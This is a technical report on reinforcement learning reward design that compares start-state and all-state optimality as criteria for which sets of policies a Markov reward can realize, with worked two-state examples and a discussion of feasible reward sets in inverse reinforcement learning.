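# Start-State Value and All-State Optimality as Targets of Reward Constraints

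## Environments, rewards and the two criteria

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, where a reward is a number it receives after each action. Reward design is the problem of choosing these numbers so that the behaviour that collects the most reward is the behaviour the designer wanted. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) formalized this problem by asking whether, given a list of behaviours a designer would accept, some reward makes exactly those behaviours optimal, and if so, which reward. The answer depends on what "optimal" means. It can mean that a behaviour collects the most reward from the situation in which the agent starts, or from every situation the agent could be in. The two standards put different constraints on the reward, so for a given list of behaviours, a suitable reward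 may exist under one standard but not the other.

### Environment, policy and value

An environment is a Markov decision process without its reward. It consists of finite sets of states and actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after action a in state s, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a start state s0. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Abel and colleagues count the discount factor as part of the environment, so the designer cannot choose it.

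A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state. Environments in the experiments of Abel and colleagues have four states and three actions by default, which gives 3⁴ = 81 deterministic policies. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) also covers wider classes, with policies that randomize or depend on the whole history. Here "policy" means a deterministic one unless otherwise stated.

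A Markov reward R(s, a) assigns a number to each state-action pair, regardless of earlier steps, so it can be written as a list of numbers. Abel and colleagues also allow the reward to depend on the next state. When the environment is fixed, the simpler form is just as general because, as Grand-Clément notes, replacing R(s, a, s′) with its average over the next state leaves every policy's value unchanged.

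The value of a policy π from a state s is the total reward it can expect to collect from there, with later rewards shrunk by the discount factor:

V^π(s) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t. With γ = 0.5, a reward two steps away counts for a quarter of the same reward now. The value also satisfies a recursion, which is usually the easiest way to compute it:

V^π(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V^π(s′), summed over next states s′.

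If the agent starts in a random state, the quantity of interest is the average of these values under the start distribution. Abel and colleagues point out that a single start state s0 also covers this case, because one can add a new start state from which every action leads to a state drawn from that distribution.

### Visitation vectors make the value linear in the reward

The visitation vector ρ^π has one entry for each state-action pair. The entry is the expected discounted number of times that π takes action a in state s, counted from the start:

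ρ^π(s, a) = Σ γᵗ · Pr(state s and action a at step t), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

Other names for the same object are "occupancy measure" and "state-action frequencies". Its entries add up to 1/(1 − γ), because the agent takes exactly one action at each step and the weights 1, γ, γ², … have that sum. Some authors, including Szepesvári (2020) in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, multiply the vector by 1 − γ to make its entries sum to one, so numbers from different papers may differ by that factor.

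The vector is useful because of a short calculation. At step t the expected reward is the sum, over all pairs, of the probability of the pair times its reward. Multiply by γᵗ, add over all t, and collect the terms that belong to the same pair:

V^π(s0) = Σ ρ^π(s, a) R(s, a) = ρ^π · R.

The start value is a dot product. The visitation vector depends only on the environment and the policy, so the designer can compute it before choosing any reward at all. The demand that π earn more than π′ from s0 then becomes

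(ρ^π − ρ^π′) · R > 0,

which is a linear inequality in the unknown numbers R(s, a). An agent that searches for a policy under a known reward has no such luck. In one of Grand-Clément's examples the value contains products of the probabilities with which the policy acts in different states. The designer avoids those products because the policies are fixed and only the reward is open.

Linear inequalities are useful because they can be handled by linear programming, the standard method for maximizing or minimizing a linear expression subject to linear equations and inequalities. Each inequality keeps the points on one side of a flat surface, and the solver searches the flat-sided region that remains. It may find a best point, or establish that the region is empty or that the expression can be improved without limit. Some algorithms do this in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no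 faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) sets out the familiar linear programs for Markov decision processes, which take the reward as known and solve for values or visitation vectors. In reward design, the reward is the unknown. Linear programs cannot include strict inequalities, so the designer replaces "greater than" with "greater by at least ε" and calls ε the margin.

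### The running example

An environment with two states, s0 and s1, and two actions, a1 and a2, is enough to show most of what follows. In s0, a1 leads to s1 and a2 leads back to s0. In s1, both actions lead to s0. All transitions are deterministic, the discount factor is 0.5, and the agent starts in s0. The four policies are written π_ij, where a_i is the action taken in s0 and a_j is the action taken in s1. For example, π21 takes a2 in s0 and a1 in s1.

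Take π11 first. The agent is in s0 at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, and in s1 at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on. It takes a1 every time. The discounted count for (s0, a1) is

1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 1/(1 − 1/4) = 4/3,

and for (s1, a1) it is

1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 1/2 · 4/3 = 2/3.

We can check this without summing a series, because the discounted visits to a state equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the discounted flow into it. If x and y are the discounted visits to s0 and s1, then x = 1 + y/2 and y = x/2, which again gives x = 4/3 and y = 2/3.

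Policy π12 visits the same states at the same times. Only the action in s1 differs, so the 2/3 shifts from (s1, a1) to (s1, a2). Policy π21 stays in s0 and takes a2 at every step, so its count for (s0, a2) is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. Policy π22 has the same counts as π21 because the two differ only in s1, which neither reaches.

| Policy | (s0, a1) | (s0, a2) | (s1, a1) | (s1, a2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
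| π11 | 4/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| π12 | 4/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| π21 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| π22 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Each row sums to 2, as it should with γ = 0.5. The last two rows are identical because π21 and π22 behave the same way when started from s0, so both have start value 2R(s0, a2) for every reward R. In general, a visitation vector determines a policy only in its reached states, the ones it visits with positive probability from the start. Belomestny and colleagues state the correspondence between policies and occupancy measures with the same restriction.

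### Acceptable sets

Abel and colleagues frame reward design as a story about two characters. Alice has a task in mind, and Bob is a learning agent that maximizes reward. Alice has to turn the task into a reward for Bob. One way for her to state the task is to name a single optimal policy, but she may be content with several. So they let her name an acceptable set: any non-empty set of deterministic policies. (They call it a "set of acceptable policies", or SOAP, and they also study tasks that rank policies or trajectories, which play no part here.)

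Under their definition, a reward realizes a set of acceptable policies if those policies all tie for the highest value from the start state and every other policy has a strictly lower value from there. They also define a looser version, in which acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one, but they treat the version with ties as the standard one.

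Suppose Alice accepts only π11 in the running example. The visitation vectors turn her wish into inequalities. To beat π12 she needs

4/3 R(s0, a1) + 2/3 R(s1, a1) > 4/3 R(s0, a1) + 2/3 R(s1, a2),

which boils down to R(s1, a1) > R(s1, a2). To beat π21 and π22 she needs

4/3 R(s0, a1) + 2/3 R(s1, a1) > 2R(s0, a2).

A reward of 1 for a1 in either state and 0 for a2 satisfies both criteria. Under this reward, policy π11 has a start-state value of 2, π12 has 4/3, and the other two policies have 0.

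Now suppose she accepts only π21. The reward would have to satisfy 2R(s0, a2) > 2R(s0, a2), which is impossible. Abel and colleagues use this same set, in a two-state environment of the same kind, as one of their two main examples of a task that no Markov reward can express. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, treats such sets as degenerate and excludes them by requiring an acceptable set to be "consistent", which means that no policy in it shares a visitation vector with an unacceptable one. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, reject the preference for π21 over π22. The two policies produce the same distribution over histories, so under the paper's assumptions anyone who judges policies by what happens must be indifferent between them.

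All of this assumes that start-state value is the right test of whether a reward realizes a task. Abel and colleagues list this as the last of their six assumptions, and they chose it mainly for simplicity.

### Three criteria

Under the start-state criterion, a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value from s0. Its behaviour in states it never reaches from s0 does not affect whether it is optimal.

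Under the all-state criterion, a policy is optimal only if it achieves the highest possible value from every state, including states it would never reach from s0. This is the usual textbook meaning of "optimal". Stachurski, Yang and Yang (2024) use it in *Dynamic Programming*, as do Belomestny and colleagues. Grand-Clément keeps "optimal" for the start-state criterion and calls the all-state one "uniformly optimal". In work on what rewards can express, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, describe a task as a set of optimal policies given by the actions allowed in each state, which is the all-state meaning.

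Under either criterion, a reward realizes an acceptable set if the optimal policies are exactly those in the set. For a given reward, any policy that is optimal from every state is also optimal from s0, so the all-state optimal policies are a subset of the start-state optimal ones.

A stronger demand, the everywhere-better criterion, requires each acceptable policy to have a higher value than each unacceptable one from every state. An unacceptable policy must therefore fall short of the best value in every state, whereas the all-state criterion requires it to fall short in at least one. Abel and colleagues mention the stronger demand in an appendix but call it "all-state", so the term means something different there than in this report.

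In the running example, a single reward function distinguishes the three. It gives 1 for a2 in s0, 1 for a1 in s1, and 0 otherwise. The dot products give each policy's value from s0, and the recursion gives its value from s1, which is the reward it collects there plus half its value from s0.

| Policy | Value from s0 | Value from s1 |
|---|---|---|
| π11 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| π12 | 0 | 0 |
| π21 | 2 | 2 |
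| π22 | 2 | 1 |

The best value from s0 is 2, and both π21 and π22 reach it, so this reward realizes {π21, π22} under the start-state criterion. The best value from s1 is also 2, but only π21 reaches it, so the same reward realizes {π21} under the all-state criterion. No reward realizes {π21} under the everywhere-better criterion, because π21 can never have a higher value than π22 from s0.

### A policy that is best from every state always exists

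In an ordinary Markov decision process, any reward has at least one deterministic policy that is optimal from every state at once. Optimality from every state is therefore always possible, without a trade-off between states. Grand-Clément calls the theorem that contains this result the "fundamental theorem of MDPs", and its proof is short enough to sketch.

Start with any list v of guesses, one number per state. Replace each guess by the best one-step plan that relies on the old guesses:

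new v(s) = the largest, over actions a, of R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

Applying this update to two different starting lists shrinks the largest gap between them by at least a factor γ each round. Repetition therefore drives every starting list to the same limit v*, which the update leaves unchanged. A policy that picks, in each state, an action attaining the maximum for v* satisfies its value recursion with v*, so its value is v* in every state. Any other policy uses actions that are at most as good for v*, so one round of its own recursion, applied to v*, gives numbers no higher than v*. Further rounds never raise these numbers, and they settle at that policy's value, so no policy exceeds v* in any state. In the table above, v* is 2 in both states, and π21 is the policy that attains it.

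A designer who adopts the all-state criterion is therefore always asking for a kind of optimality that exists. This does not settle whether a reward can make a particular acceptable set optimal in this sense.

The guarantee depends on there being a single reward and no side conditions. Szepesvári gives a two-state problem in which the agent must also keep its value under a second reward at or above zero. From the left state it can stay, or move right, which earns 1 under the main reward and −1 under the second. On the right it can only stay, and it earns 1 under both. He sets the discount factor to zero, so only the first step counts. If the agent starts on the left with probability β, where β is above one half, the best policy that depends only on the current state stays there with probability (2β − 1)/β. That is 2/3 when β is 3/4, and 1 when the agent always starts on the left. No single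 such policy is therefore best for every starting distribution.

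## Choosing between the start-state and the all-state criterion

The two criteria can disagree about a policy only when it takes a suboptimal action in a state it never reaches from the start state. This follows from a short identity that also gives the exact loss in value from each suboptimal action.

### The cost of a wrong action

As before, v*(s) is the highest value that any policy achieves from state s. The optimal Q-function Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s once and acting optimally from the next step on:

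Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v*(s′), summed over next states s′.

The best action in a state has a Q-value of exactly v*(s), and no action has a higher one. The loss of a policy π in state s is therefore never negative:

L(s) = v*(s) − Q*(s, π(s)).

This is what a single use of π's action costs an agent that otherwise acts perfectly. Write ρ^π(s) for the discounted visits to s, the sum of the visitation vector's entries for that state. The policy's shortfall from the start is then

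v*(s0) − V^π(s0) = Σ ρ^π(s) L(s), summed over all states s.

To prove it, let D(s) = v*(s) − V^π(s) be the shortfall from state s, and split it at Q*(s, π(s)):

D(s) = [v*(s) − Q*(s, π(s))] + [Q*(s, π(s)) − V^π(s)].

The first bracket is L(s). In the second, both terms contain the reward R(s, π(s)), which cancels and leaves γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) D(s′). So the shortfall in a state is the loss there plus γ times the expected shortfall one step later. Apply the same rule to that later shortfall, then to the next one, and so on. After n rounds, D(s0) equals the expected losses at steps 0 to n − 1, weighted by 1, γ, γ², …, plus a remainder no larger than γⁿ times the largest D. The remainder vanishes as n grows. When we collect the losses by state, each L(s) has as its weight the discounted number of visits to s. (Textbooks call the general version, which compares any two policies, the performance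 difference lemma.)

Under the earlier reward, which gives 1 for a2 in s0, 1 for a1 in s1, and 0 otherwise, the best value is 2 in both states. The right action in each state has a Q-value of 2 and the wrong one has 0 + 0.5 · 2 = 1, so each wrong action has a loss of 1.

| Policy | Loss in s0 | Loss in s1 | Visits to s0 | Visits to s1 | Shortfall from s0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π11 | 1 | 0 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
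| π12 | 1 | 1 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 |
| π21 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| π22 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting the last column from 2 gives the start values 2/3, 0, 2 and 2, as the dot products did.

No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is zero only if every term is zero. A term is zero if the action is a best one or if the policy never reaches the state. A policy is therefore optimal from the start exactly when it picks a best action, measured by Q*, in every state it reaches. Policy π22 picks the wrong action in s1, but it never reaches s1, so that term is zero.

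Late mistakes also have little effect on the start-state value. With γ = 0.5, a state that the agent cannot enter before step 10 has at most 0.5¹⁰/(1 − 0.5) = 1/512 discounted visits. A policy with a loss of 1 there and none elsewhere has a start-state value at most about 0.002 below the optimum. It still fails the start-state criterion, but a learner that works from noisy estimates could easily miss the difference.

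### When the criteria agree

The identity holds for any start state, with visits counted from that state. Suppose π reaches every state from s0 and is optimal from s0. Then its loss is zero in every state, so by the identity its shortfall is zero from every start state. A policy that reaches every state from s0 is therefore optimal from s0 exactly when it is optimal from every state. In the running example, this applies to π11 and π12, which alternate between the two states, but not to π21 and π22, which never leave s0.

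Stachurski and colleagues asked the more general question of when optimality from any single state guarantees optimality from all of them. States and actions in their setting may form continuous spaces, which is why their list of assumptions is long:

- The discount factor lies strictly between 0 and 1.
- The reward is bounded and continuous in state and action.
- The feasible actions in each state form a non-empty compact set that varies continuously with the state.
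- The expected value of any bounded continuous function of the next state is continuous in the current state and action.

A finite environment meets the last three conditions automatically. The theorem applies to a policy whose transitions are "strongly irreducible". In a finite environment, this is ordinary irreducibility, which means that an agent following the policy can get from any state to any other. For such a policy, three statements are equivalent: it is optimal from at least one state, it has the highest average value under at least one start distribution, and it is optimal from every state.

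The proof is close to the argument above. If a policy is optimal from state x, its expected shortfall after any number of steps from x must be zero. If its shortfall were positive in some state y, then by irreducibility the agent would be in y with positive probability after some number of steps, and the expected shortfall at that step would be positive, contradicting this.

Irreducibility here is a property of the policy, so a well-connected environment does not guarantee it. In the running example, some policy leads from each state to the other, but π21 never leaves s0. Stachurski and colleagues use a different two-state example to show that the condition cannot be dropped. In their example, each state leads only to itself, and the discount factor is 0.9. One policy has the best possible value of 20 from the second state but a value of 0 from the first, where 10 is achievable.

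If the designer knows the start state, the two criteria agree whenever every policy reaches every state from it, which is a weaker condition than irreducibility. If the running example starts in s1, for instance, both actions there lead to s0, so every policy reaches both states. The two criteria then agree under any reward on all four policies, including π21, which is not irreducible because it never returns to s1.

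The two criteria also agree on sets of acceptable policies if every acceptable policy reaches every state. In that case, a reward realizes the set under one criterion exactly when it does so under the other. Suppose first that the policies optimal from s0 are exactly the acceptable ones. Each of these is also optimal from every state, because it reaches every state. No other policy is optimal from every state, since it would then be optimal from s0 too. Conversely, suppose the policies optimal from every state are exactly the acceptable ones, and let π be any policy optimal from s0. Replacing π's actions in unreached states with optimal ones gives a policy that is optimal from every state. This new policy is therefore acceptable and reaches every state. Since π visits the same states, it had no unreached states, so no actions were replaced and π is itself acceptable.

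Stachurski and colleagues also tested what happens when reachability fails. In their savings problem, an agent divides its wealth between consumption and saving each period, earns a random return on its savings, and receives random income. They trained a neural network to maximize lifetime value only from a starting wealth of 1. When the random shocks could take any positive value, so that wealth could reach any level, the trained policy closely matched a benchmark solution computed for all wealth levels. They then limited the return factor to between 0.5 and 0.8 and income to between 1 and 8. Under these limits, wealth that starts at 1 can never exceed 40, even if the agent consumes nothing. The trained policy stayed close to optimal at low wealth but deteriorated at levels the agent could not reach, and longer training did not help. Training from a starting wealth of 50 gave good behaviour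 over a wider range, though still not at very high wealth.

### Turning an all-state problem into a start-state problem

A suitable start distribution removes the difference between the criteria altogether. Let the agent start in state s with probability μ(s), and let every μ(s) be positive. A policy's average shortfall is

Σ μ(s) [v*(s) − V^π(s)], summed over all states s.

Again no term is negative, and now every weight is positive, so the average is zero only if the policy is optimal from every state. The start-state criterion under μ is therefore equivalent to the all-state criterion. Stachurski and colleagues prove the corresponding result for general state spaces: a policy with the highest possible average value is optimal from all states except possibly a set that has zero probability under the start distribution.

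In the running example, suppose the agent starts in s0 or s1 with equal probability. Averaging the visits from the two starts gives new visitation vectors. The last column gives each policy's average value under the reward from the table above.

| Policy | (s0, a1) | (s0, a2) | (s1, a1) | (s1, a2) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π11 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| π12 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| π21 | 0 | 3/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 2 |
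| π22 | 0 | 3/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/2 |

Policies π21 and π22 no longer share a vector, and π21 alone has the highest value. The set {π21} is now realizable, though no reward can realize it from s0. Bowling and colleagues' objection to preferring π21 to π22 also no longer applies, because the two policies now produce different histories whenever the agent starts in s1.

A designer whose tools accept only a single start state can encode μ by adding a new start state, as described earlier. A policy's value from the new state is the reward there plus γ times its average value under μ, so the ranking of policies stays the same. If the new state has several actions, each old policy becomes several copies that differ only in their action there, and the acceptable set must contain all copies of a policy or none. Giving the new state a single action avoids this duplication.

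The exact weights don't change which policies are optimal, but they do change the size of the gaps between policies. If the agent starts in s1 with probability δ and in s0 otherwise, π22 falls short of π21 by δ. A weight of one in a thousand meets the theory's requirement but leaves a gap of only 0.001. Stachurski and colleagues warn that wide start distributions can be impractical because averaging values over a large or continuous state space takes a lot of computation. This is hardly a concern in a small finite environment, where a different start distribution only changes the constants in the linear equations for the visits.

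A designer cannot do the reverse and turn a start-state problem into an all-state one by deleting the unreached states, because different policies leave different states unreached. For example, policy π21 never enters s1, but π11 spends a third of its discounted time there.

### The answer that Abel and colleagues give

Abel and colleagues restrict attention to start-state value for simplicity, as they explain under the fourth question in an appendix of anticipated questions. One of the two alternatives they consider is the expected value under some start distribution, which they call identical to start-state value because of the added start state. A distribution with positive weight on every state yields the all-state criterion, so their framework already covers all-state optimality with one extra state, though they do not draw this conclusion.

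The other alternative is to require that each acceptable policy have a higher value than each unacceptable one from every state. They find this "slightly more complicated" and set it aside. They add that many tasks that no reward can express under the start-state criterion also can't be expressed under this one, such as choosing a1 in exactly one of two states.

The everywhere-better criterion, which Abel and colleagues set aside, is much harder to satisfy than all-state optimality. Suppose an acceptable policy and an unacceptable neighbour differ only in state x. If the acceptable policy never reaches x from some state y, the two have the same value from y, and no reward can separate them there. The everywhere-better criterion therefore requires the acceptable policy to reach x from every state. If only one policy is acceptable, this must hold for every state with a choice of actions, which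 in practice means that the policy must be irreducible. All-state optimality does not require this, since two policies may tie from s0 as long as their values differ from s1. The extra complication that Abel and colleagues mention is therefore not an argument against the all-state criterion as defined here.

### A dispute in inverse reinforcement learning

The best-documented disagreement over the two criteria comes from inverse reinforcement learning, where the task is to infer a reward from an expert's demonstrations. Demonstrations never determine a unique reward. For example, a constant reward makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any expert's behavior. Metelli and colleagues therefore proposed in 2021 to compute the feasible reward set, which contains every reward under which the expert's policy is optimal. As in reward design, "optimal" can mean optimal from the start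 state or optimal from every state.

Metelli and colleagues used the all-state reading, in which a reward is compatible with the expert if the expert's action is optimal in every state. In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) replaced it with the start-state reading, which only requires the expert's policy to have the highest expected return from the start distribution. Their tasks last a fixed number of steps, and rewards and policies may change from step to step, so a state paired with a step number corresponds to a state in this report. Both definitions are weaker than realization, because the expert's policy only has to be one of the optimal policies.

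The main theorem about the new set uses the Q-function of a policy, which gives the value of taking some action once and following that policy afterwards. A reward belongs to the new set exactly when, in every state the expert reaches, the expert's action has at least as high a Q-value as any other action under every policy that copies the expert in those states, whatever that policy does elsewhere.

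The running example shows why the expert's own Q-function would not be enough. Let the expert follow π22, and let a2 in s0 earn 1, a1 in s1 earn 10, and everything else 0. Staying in s0 is worth 2. Under π22, deviating to a1 in s0 leads to s1, where the agent takes a2, earns nothing and returns to s0. The deviation is therefore worth only 0.5, and the expert looks optimal. But π21 also matches the expert in s0, and it takes a1 in s1, which earns 10. Under π21's Q-function the deviation is worth 5.5, more than the 2 from staying, so the reward fails the test. This is the correct result, because π11 earns 20/3 from the start state and the expert earns only 2.

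Testing against all such policies is equivalent to using Q*, since one of them acts optimally in every state the expert never visits. Lazzati and colleagues give this second form in an appendix, and it matches the result of the loss identity in the discounted setting.

#### How the two sets differ

Every reward in the old set is also in the new one, because a policy that is optimal from every state is optimal from the start. For an expert who follows π21, the old definition requires

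R(s1, a1) ≥ R(s1, a2) and 3R(s0, a2) ≥ 2R(s0, a1) + R(s1, a1).

The new definition drops the first condition and requires

3R(s0, a2) ≥ 2R(s0, a1) + the larger of R(s1, a1) and R(s1, a2).

A reward of 1 for a2 in both states and 0 for a1 satisfies the new definition but not the old one, although it does satisfy the old one for an expert who follows π22. Lazzati and colleagues prove that, in general, the new set is the union of the old sets for all policies that agree with the expert in the states the expert reaches.

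They note that the two sets are equal when the expert reaches every state. The converse also holds if every unreached state offers at least two actions. Suppose a policy matches the expert's except in one unreached state, and the reward is 1 for following this policy in any state and 0 for departing from it. The expert is then optimal from the start but not from the state where the two policies differ, so this reward is in the new set but not the old one.

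#### The argument from data

One argument for the change comes from the offline setting, where the learner has a fixed collection of demonstrations and cannot ask the expert for more. Whether a reward belongs to the old set depends partly on what the expert would do in states it never enters, and the demonstrations contain no evidence about that. The new set avoids this problem because it depends only on the expert's actions in the states it visits. Lazzati and colleagues also argue that if the reward serves only to train a policy with the highest return from the same start distribution, the expert need not be optimal anywhere else.

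They also work out which rewards a cautious learner could keep under the old definition. Suppose the data miss at least one state at every step, and the learner keeps only the rewards that are compatible whatever the missing facts turn out to be. These rewards are almost constant. At each step after the first, the expert's actions and all actions in missed states earn the same amount, and other actions earn no more than that. Because the expert's action in a missed state is unknown, a safe reward must make every action there optimal, wherever those actions might lead. All states at the next step must therefore have the same value.

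Missing data can still cause problems under the new definition. To know that deviating from the expert's path does not increase the return, the learner must know where the deviation leads. Lazzati and colleagues prove that neither set is learnable in general when the data leave out part of the environment. For the new set, this result applies if some policy can reach one of the missing states. They therefore aim to learn two substitutes: the largest learnable set contained in the new set and the smallest learnable set that contains it.

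Little of this applies to a designer like Alice, because she writes the acceptable set herself and knows the environment, so she can say what should happen in any state. The argument from purpose does apply to her, but only as long as the agent keeps starting where she assumed it would.

#### Current usage

More recent work has mostly kept the start-state definition. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) uses it and describes the earlier definitions as more restrictive. The paper also makes membership a matter of degree, with a reward counting as more compatible with the expert when the expert's shortfall under it is smaller. By the loss identity, that shortfall is a sum of visits times losses, so the expert's behaviour in states it never reaches does not affect compatibility.

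*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) extends the start-state definition to several imperfect experts. Each expert has a declared limit on how far its value, measured from the start distribution, may fall short of optimal. A reward is feasible if every expert stays within its limit, and each limit is a linear constraint on the reward.

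Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, use both definitions. They define the feasible set by value from the start state, but switch to the every-state set to examine whether a prior distribution over rewards favours some policies over others, regardless of the initial state.

The every-state set has a convenient explicit form, which they take from Metelli and colleagues. Choose any number V(s) for each state and any penalty A(s, a) ≤ 0 for each action that the policy does not take. Then

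R(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) + A(s, a),

with A(s, a) = 0 for the policy's own actions. Every reward that makes the policy optimal from every state has this form, and V is then the best value v*. For π21, setting V to 2 in both states and both penalties to −1 gives back the reward in the tables above.

### What speaks for each criterion

The start-state criterion fits best when the agent always restarts in the same place and nobody will use its policy anywhere else. The standard case is a game or simulator that resets after each run. The agent then never makes mistakes in unreached states, so ruling them out would only add constraints on the reward. The all-state criterion adds constraints even when the designer has no opinion about those states, because the reward must then make every action there equally good. Suppose Alice accepts both π21 and π22 because she does not care what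 the agent does in s1. The start-state criterion only requires R(s0, a2) to be large enough to keep the agent in s0, but the all-state criterion also requires both actions in s1 to be optimal, so R(s1, a1) must equal R(s1, a2) exactly.

Partial demonstrations also favor the start-state criterion. If Alice compiled her acceptable set by watching an expert, she has no evidence about how to act in the states the expert avoided. Under the all-state criterion, anything she specifies for those states is a guess that the reward will have to enforce.

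Disturbances are an argument for the all-state criterion only if the designer has left them out of the transition probabilities. Suppose a2 in s0 fails one time in ten and sends the agent to s1. If Alice includes this in the environment, π21 and π22 both reach s1, with about 0.095 discounted visits. Under the reward in the tables, the start-state value of π22 is then about 0.095 lower than that of π21, so the start-state criterion separates the two policies. If she does not know about the fault, π22 counts as optimal under the start-state criterion but takes the wrong action every time the fault occurs. Similarly, if the start state changes after she has designed the reward, the start-state criterion gives no assurance about how a policy behaves from a state it did not previously reach.

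The all-state criterion also makes more sense when Alice fully controls the specification and has a specific action in mind for every state. A wish such as {π21} is then meaningful, but no reward can realize it under the start-state criterion.

The choice of criterion also depends on how the agent learns. Stachurski and colleagues point out that traditional dynamic programming converges to a policy that is optimal from every state, whereas policy-gradient methods optimize the average value under a chosen start distribution. Even if a reward realizes {π21} under the all-state criterion, a policy-gradient learner that always starts in s0 may settle on π22, because both policies earn 2 from there. A designer who adopts the all-state criterion for such a learner should also train it from a wide range of start states.

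Some criteria fall between these two. If the start distribution puts positive weight on only some states, the policy has to be optimal only from those states, which means it must take a best action in every state it reaches from them. For example, if staff may restart a delivery robot at any of three docking stations, Alice can put positive weight on those three and zero on the rest of the building.

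## Checking which policy sets a reward can realize

Once Alice has chosen a criterion, she can check whether any reward realizes her acceptable set before looking for one. The realizable sets have a simple form under each criterion, and both proofs use the same reward for one direction. To build it, she marks at least one action in every state as allowed, then assigns a reward of 0 to allowed actions and −1 to all others.

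### The all-state test

A product set is formed by choosing which actions to allow in each state and taking every policy that uses only those actions. In the running example, allowing both actions in s0 and only a1 in s1 gives {π11, π21}. Under the all-state criterion, some reward realizes an acceptable set exactly when the set is a product set.

Suppose first that the set is a product set, and use the reward that gives 0 for allowed actions and −1 for disallowed ones. No policy can earn more than 0 from any state. A policy that uses only allowed actions earns exactly 0 from every state, so it is optimal from every state. Any other policy takes a disallowed action in some state. From that state it loses 1 immediately and can never earn it back, so it isn't optimal there.

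Now suppose that some reward realizes the set. Call an action allowed in a state if it has the highest Q*-value there. By the loss identity, a policy is optimal from every state exactly when it takes an allowed action in every state. Q* depends on the reward and the environment but not on the policy, so whether an action is allowed in one state doesn't depend on what the policy does in another. Any combination of allowed actions across states therefore gives an optimal policy, so the optimal policies form a product set.

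Alice can run this test by counting the different actions that her acceptable policies take in each state and multiplying the counts. The result is the size of the smallest product set that contains her policies, so her set passes if it has exactly that many members. The policies in {π11, π22} take two different actions in each state, which gives 2 × 2 = 4, but the set has only two members, so it fails. Sometimes a set's size alone rules it out. With three actions per state, the size of a product set is a product of 1s, 2s and 3s, so no reward can make exactly five policies optimal from every state.

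*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* gives this test in an appendix, with the same reward of 0 and −1. Its version also covers randomized policies, which belong to the set if they only randomize over allowed actions. No reward can therefore make a randomized policy the only optimal one, and the appendix gives the example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. However, the paper defines an optimal policy as one with the highest average value under a start distribution, and with that definition the result fails in both directions if some policies leave states unreached. In the running example, no reward can realize the product set {π21} from s0, but a reward can realize {π11, π21, π22} from s0 even though it is not a product set, as shown below. The result is correct under the all-state criterion, or if the start distribution gives every state positive weight.

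Parts of the test appear in several other papers. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) covers the case of one allowed action per state, where a suitable reward makes a deterministic policy the only optimal one. For π21, this again requires the all-state criterion. *Beyond the Bellman Fixed Point* (2026) gives a short proof that the optimal deterministic policies are all the combinations of best actions, and *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (2026) relies on the same fact. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, state this fact for a harder problem, in which rewards and transition probabilities are uncertain and a policy is judged by its worst-case value.

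### The start-state test

Under the start-state criterion, a reward can realize an acceptable set of policies exactly when Alice can choose one or more allowed actions in each state so that the set contains every policy that takes an allowed action in each state it reaches, and no other policies. A policy's actions in states it never reaches do not affect whether it belongs to the set.

If such allowed actions exist, a reward of 0 for allowed actions and −1 for all others realizes the set. A policy that takes an allowed action in every state it reaches has value 0 from s0, the highest possible. Any other policy takes a disallowed action in some state it reaches, and it visits that state a positive discounted number of times, so its start value is below 0. Conversely, if some reward realizes the set, the allowed actions can be defined as those that are best under Q*. By the loss identity,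 the policies that are optimal from s0 are those that take a best action in every state they reach, so the set has the required form.

For a single policy, the central step of this proof is the Q* condition of Lazzati and colleagues. In a footnote, they also mention the reward of 0 and −1 as a simple way to make any observed expert optimal. Lazzati and Metelli restate the condition for discounted environments. The test for whole sets follows from the argument above.

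To find the allowed actions, Alice collects, for each state, the actions that her acceptable policies take there when they reach it. If none of them reaches a state, she can allow any action there. All her acceptable policies then qualify, and the set passes if no unacceptable policy also qualifies. In the earlier set {π11, π22}, policy π11 reaches both states and takes a1 in each, while π22 reaches only s0 and takes a2 there. Both actions are therefore allowed in s0, but only a1 is allowed in s1. Policy π21 also qualifies, but it is not in the set, so the set fails.

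#### What the two tests have in common

For a given choice of allowed actions, the reward of 0 and −1 realizes the product set under the all-state criterion. Under the start-state criterion, the realized set also includes every policy that uses disallowed actions only in states it never reaches. Different choices of allowed actions always give different product sets but may give the same start-state set, so the number of realizable sets in any environment is never larger under the start-state criterion than under the all-state criterion.

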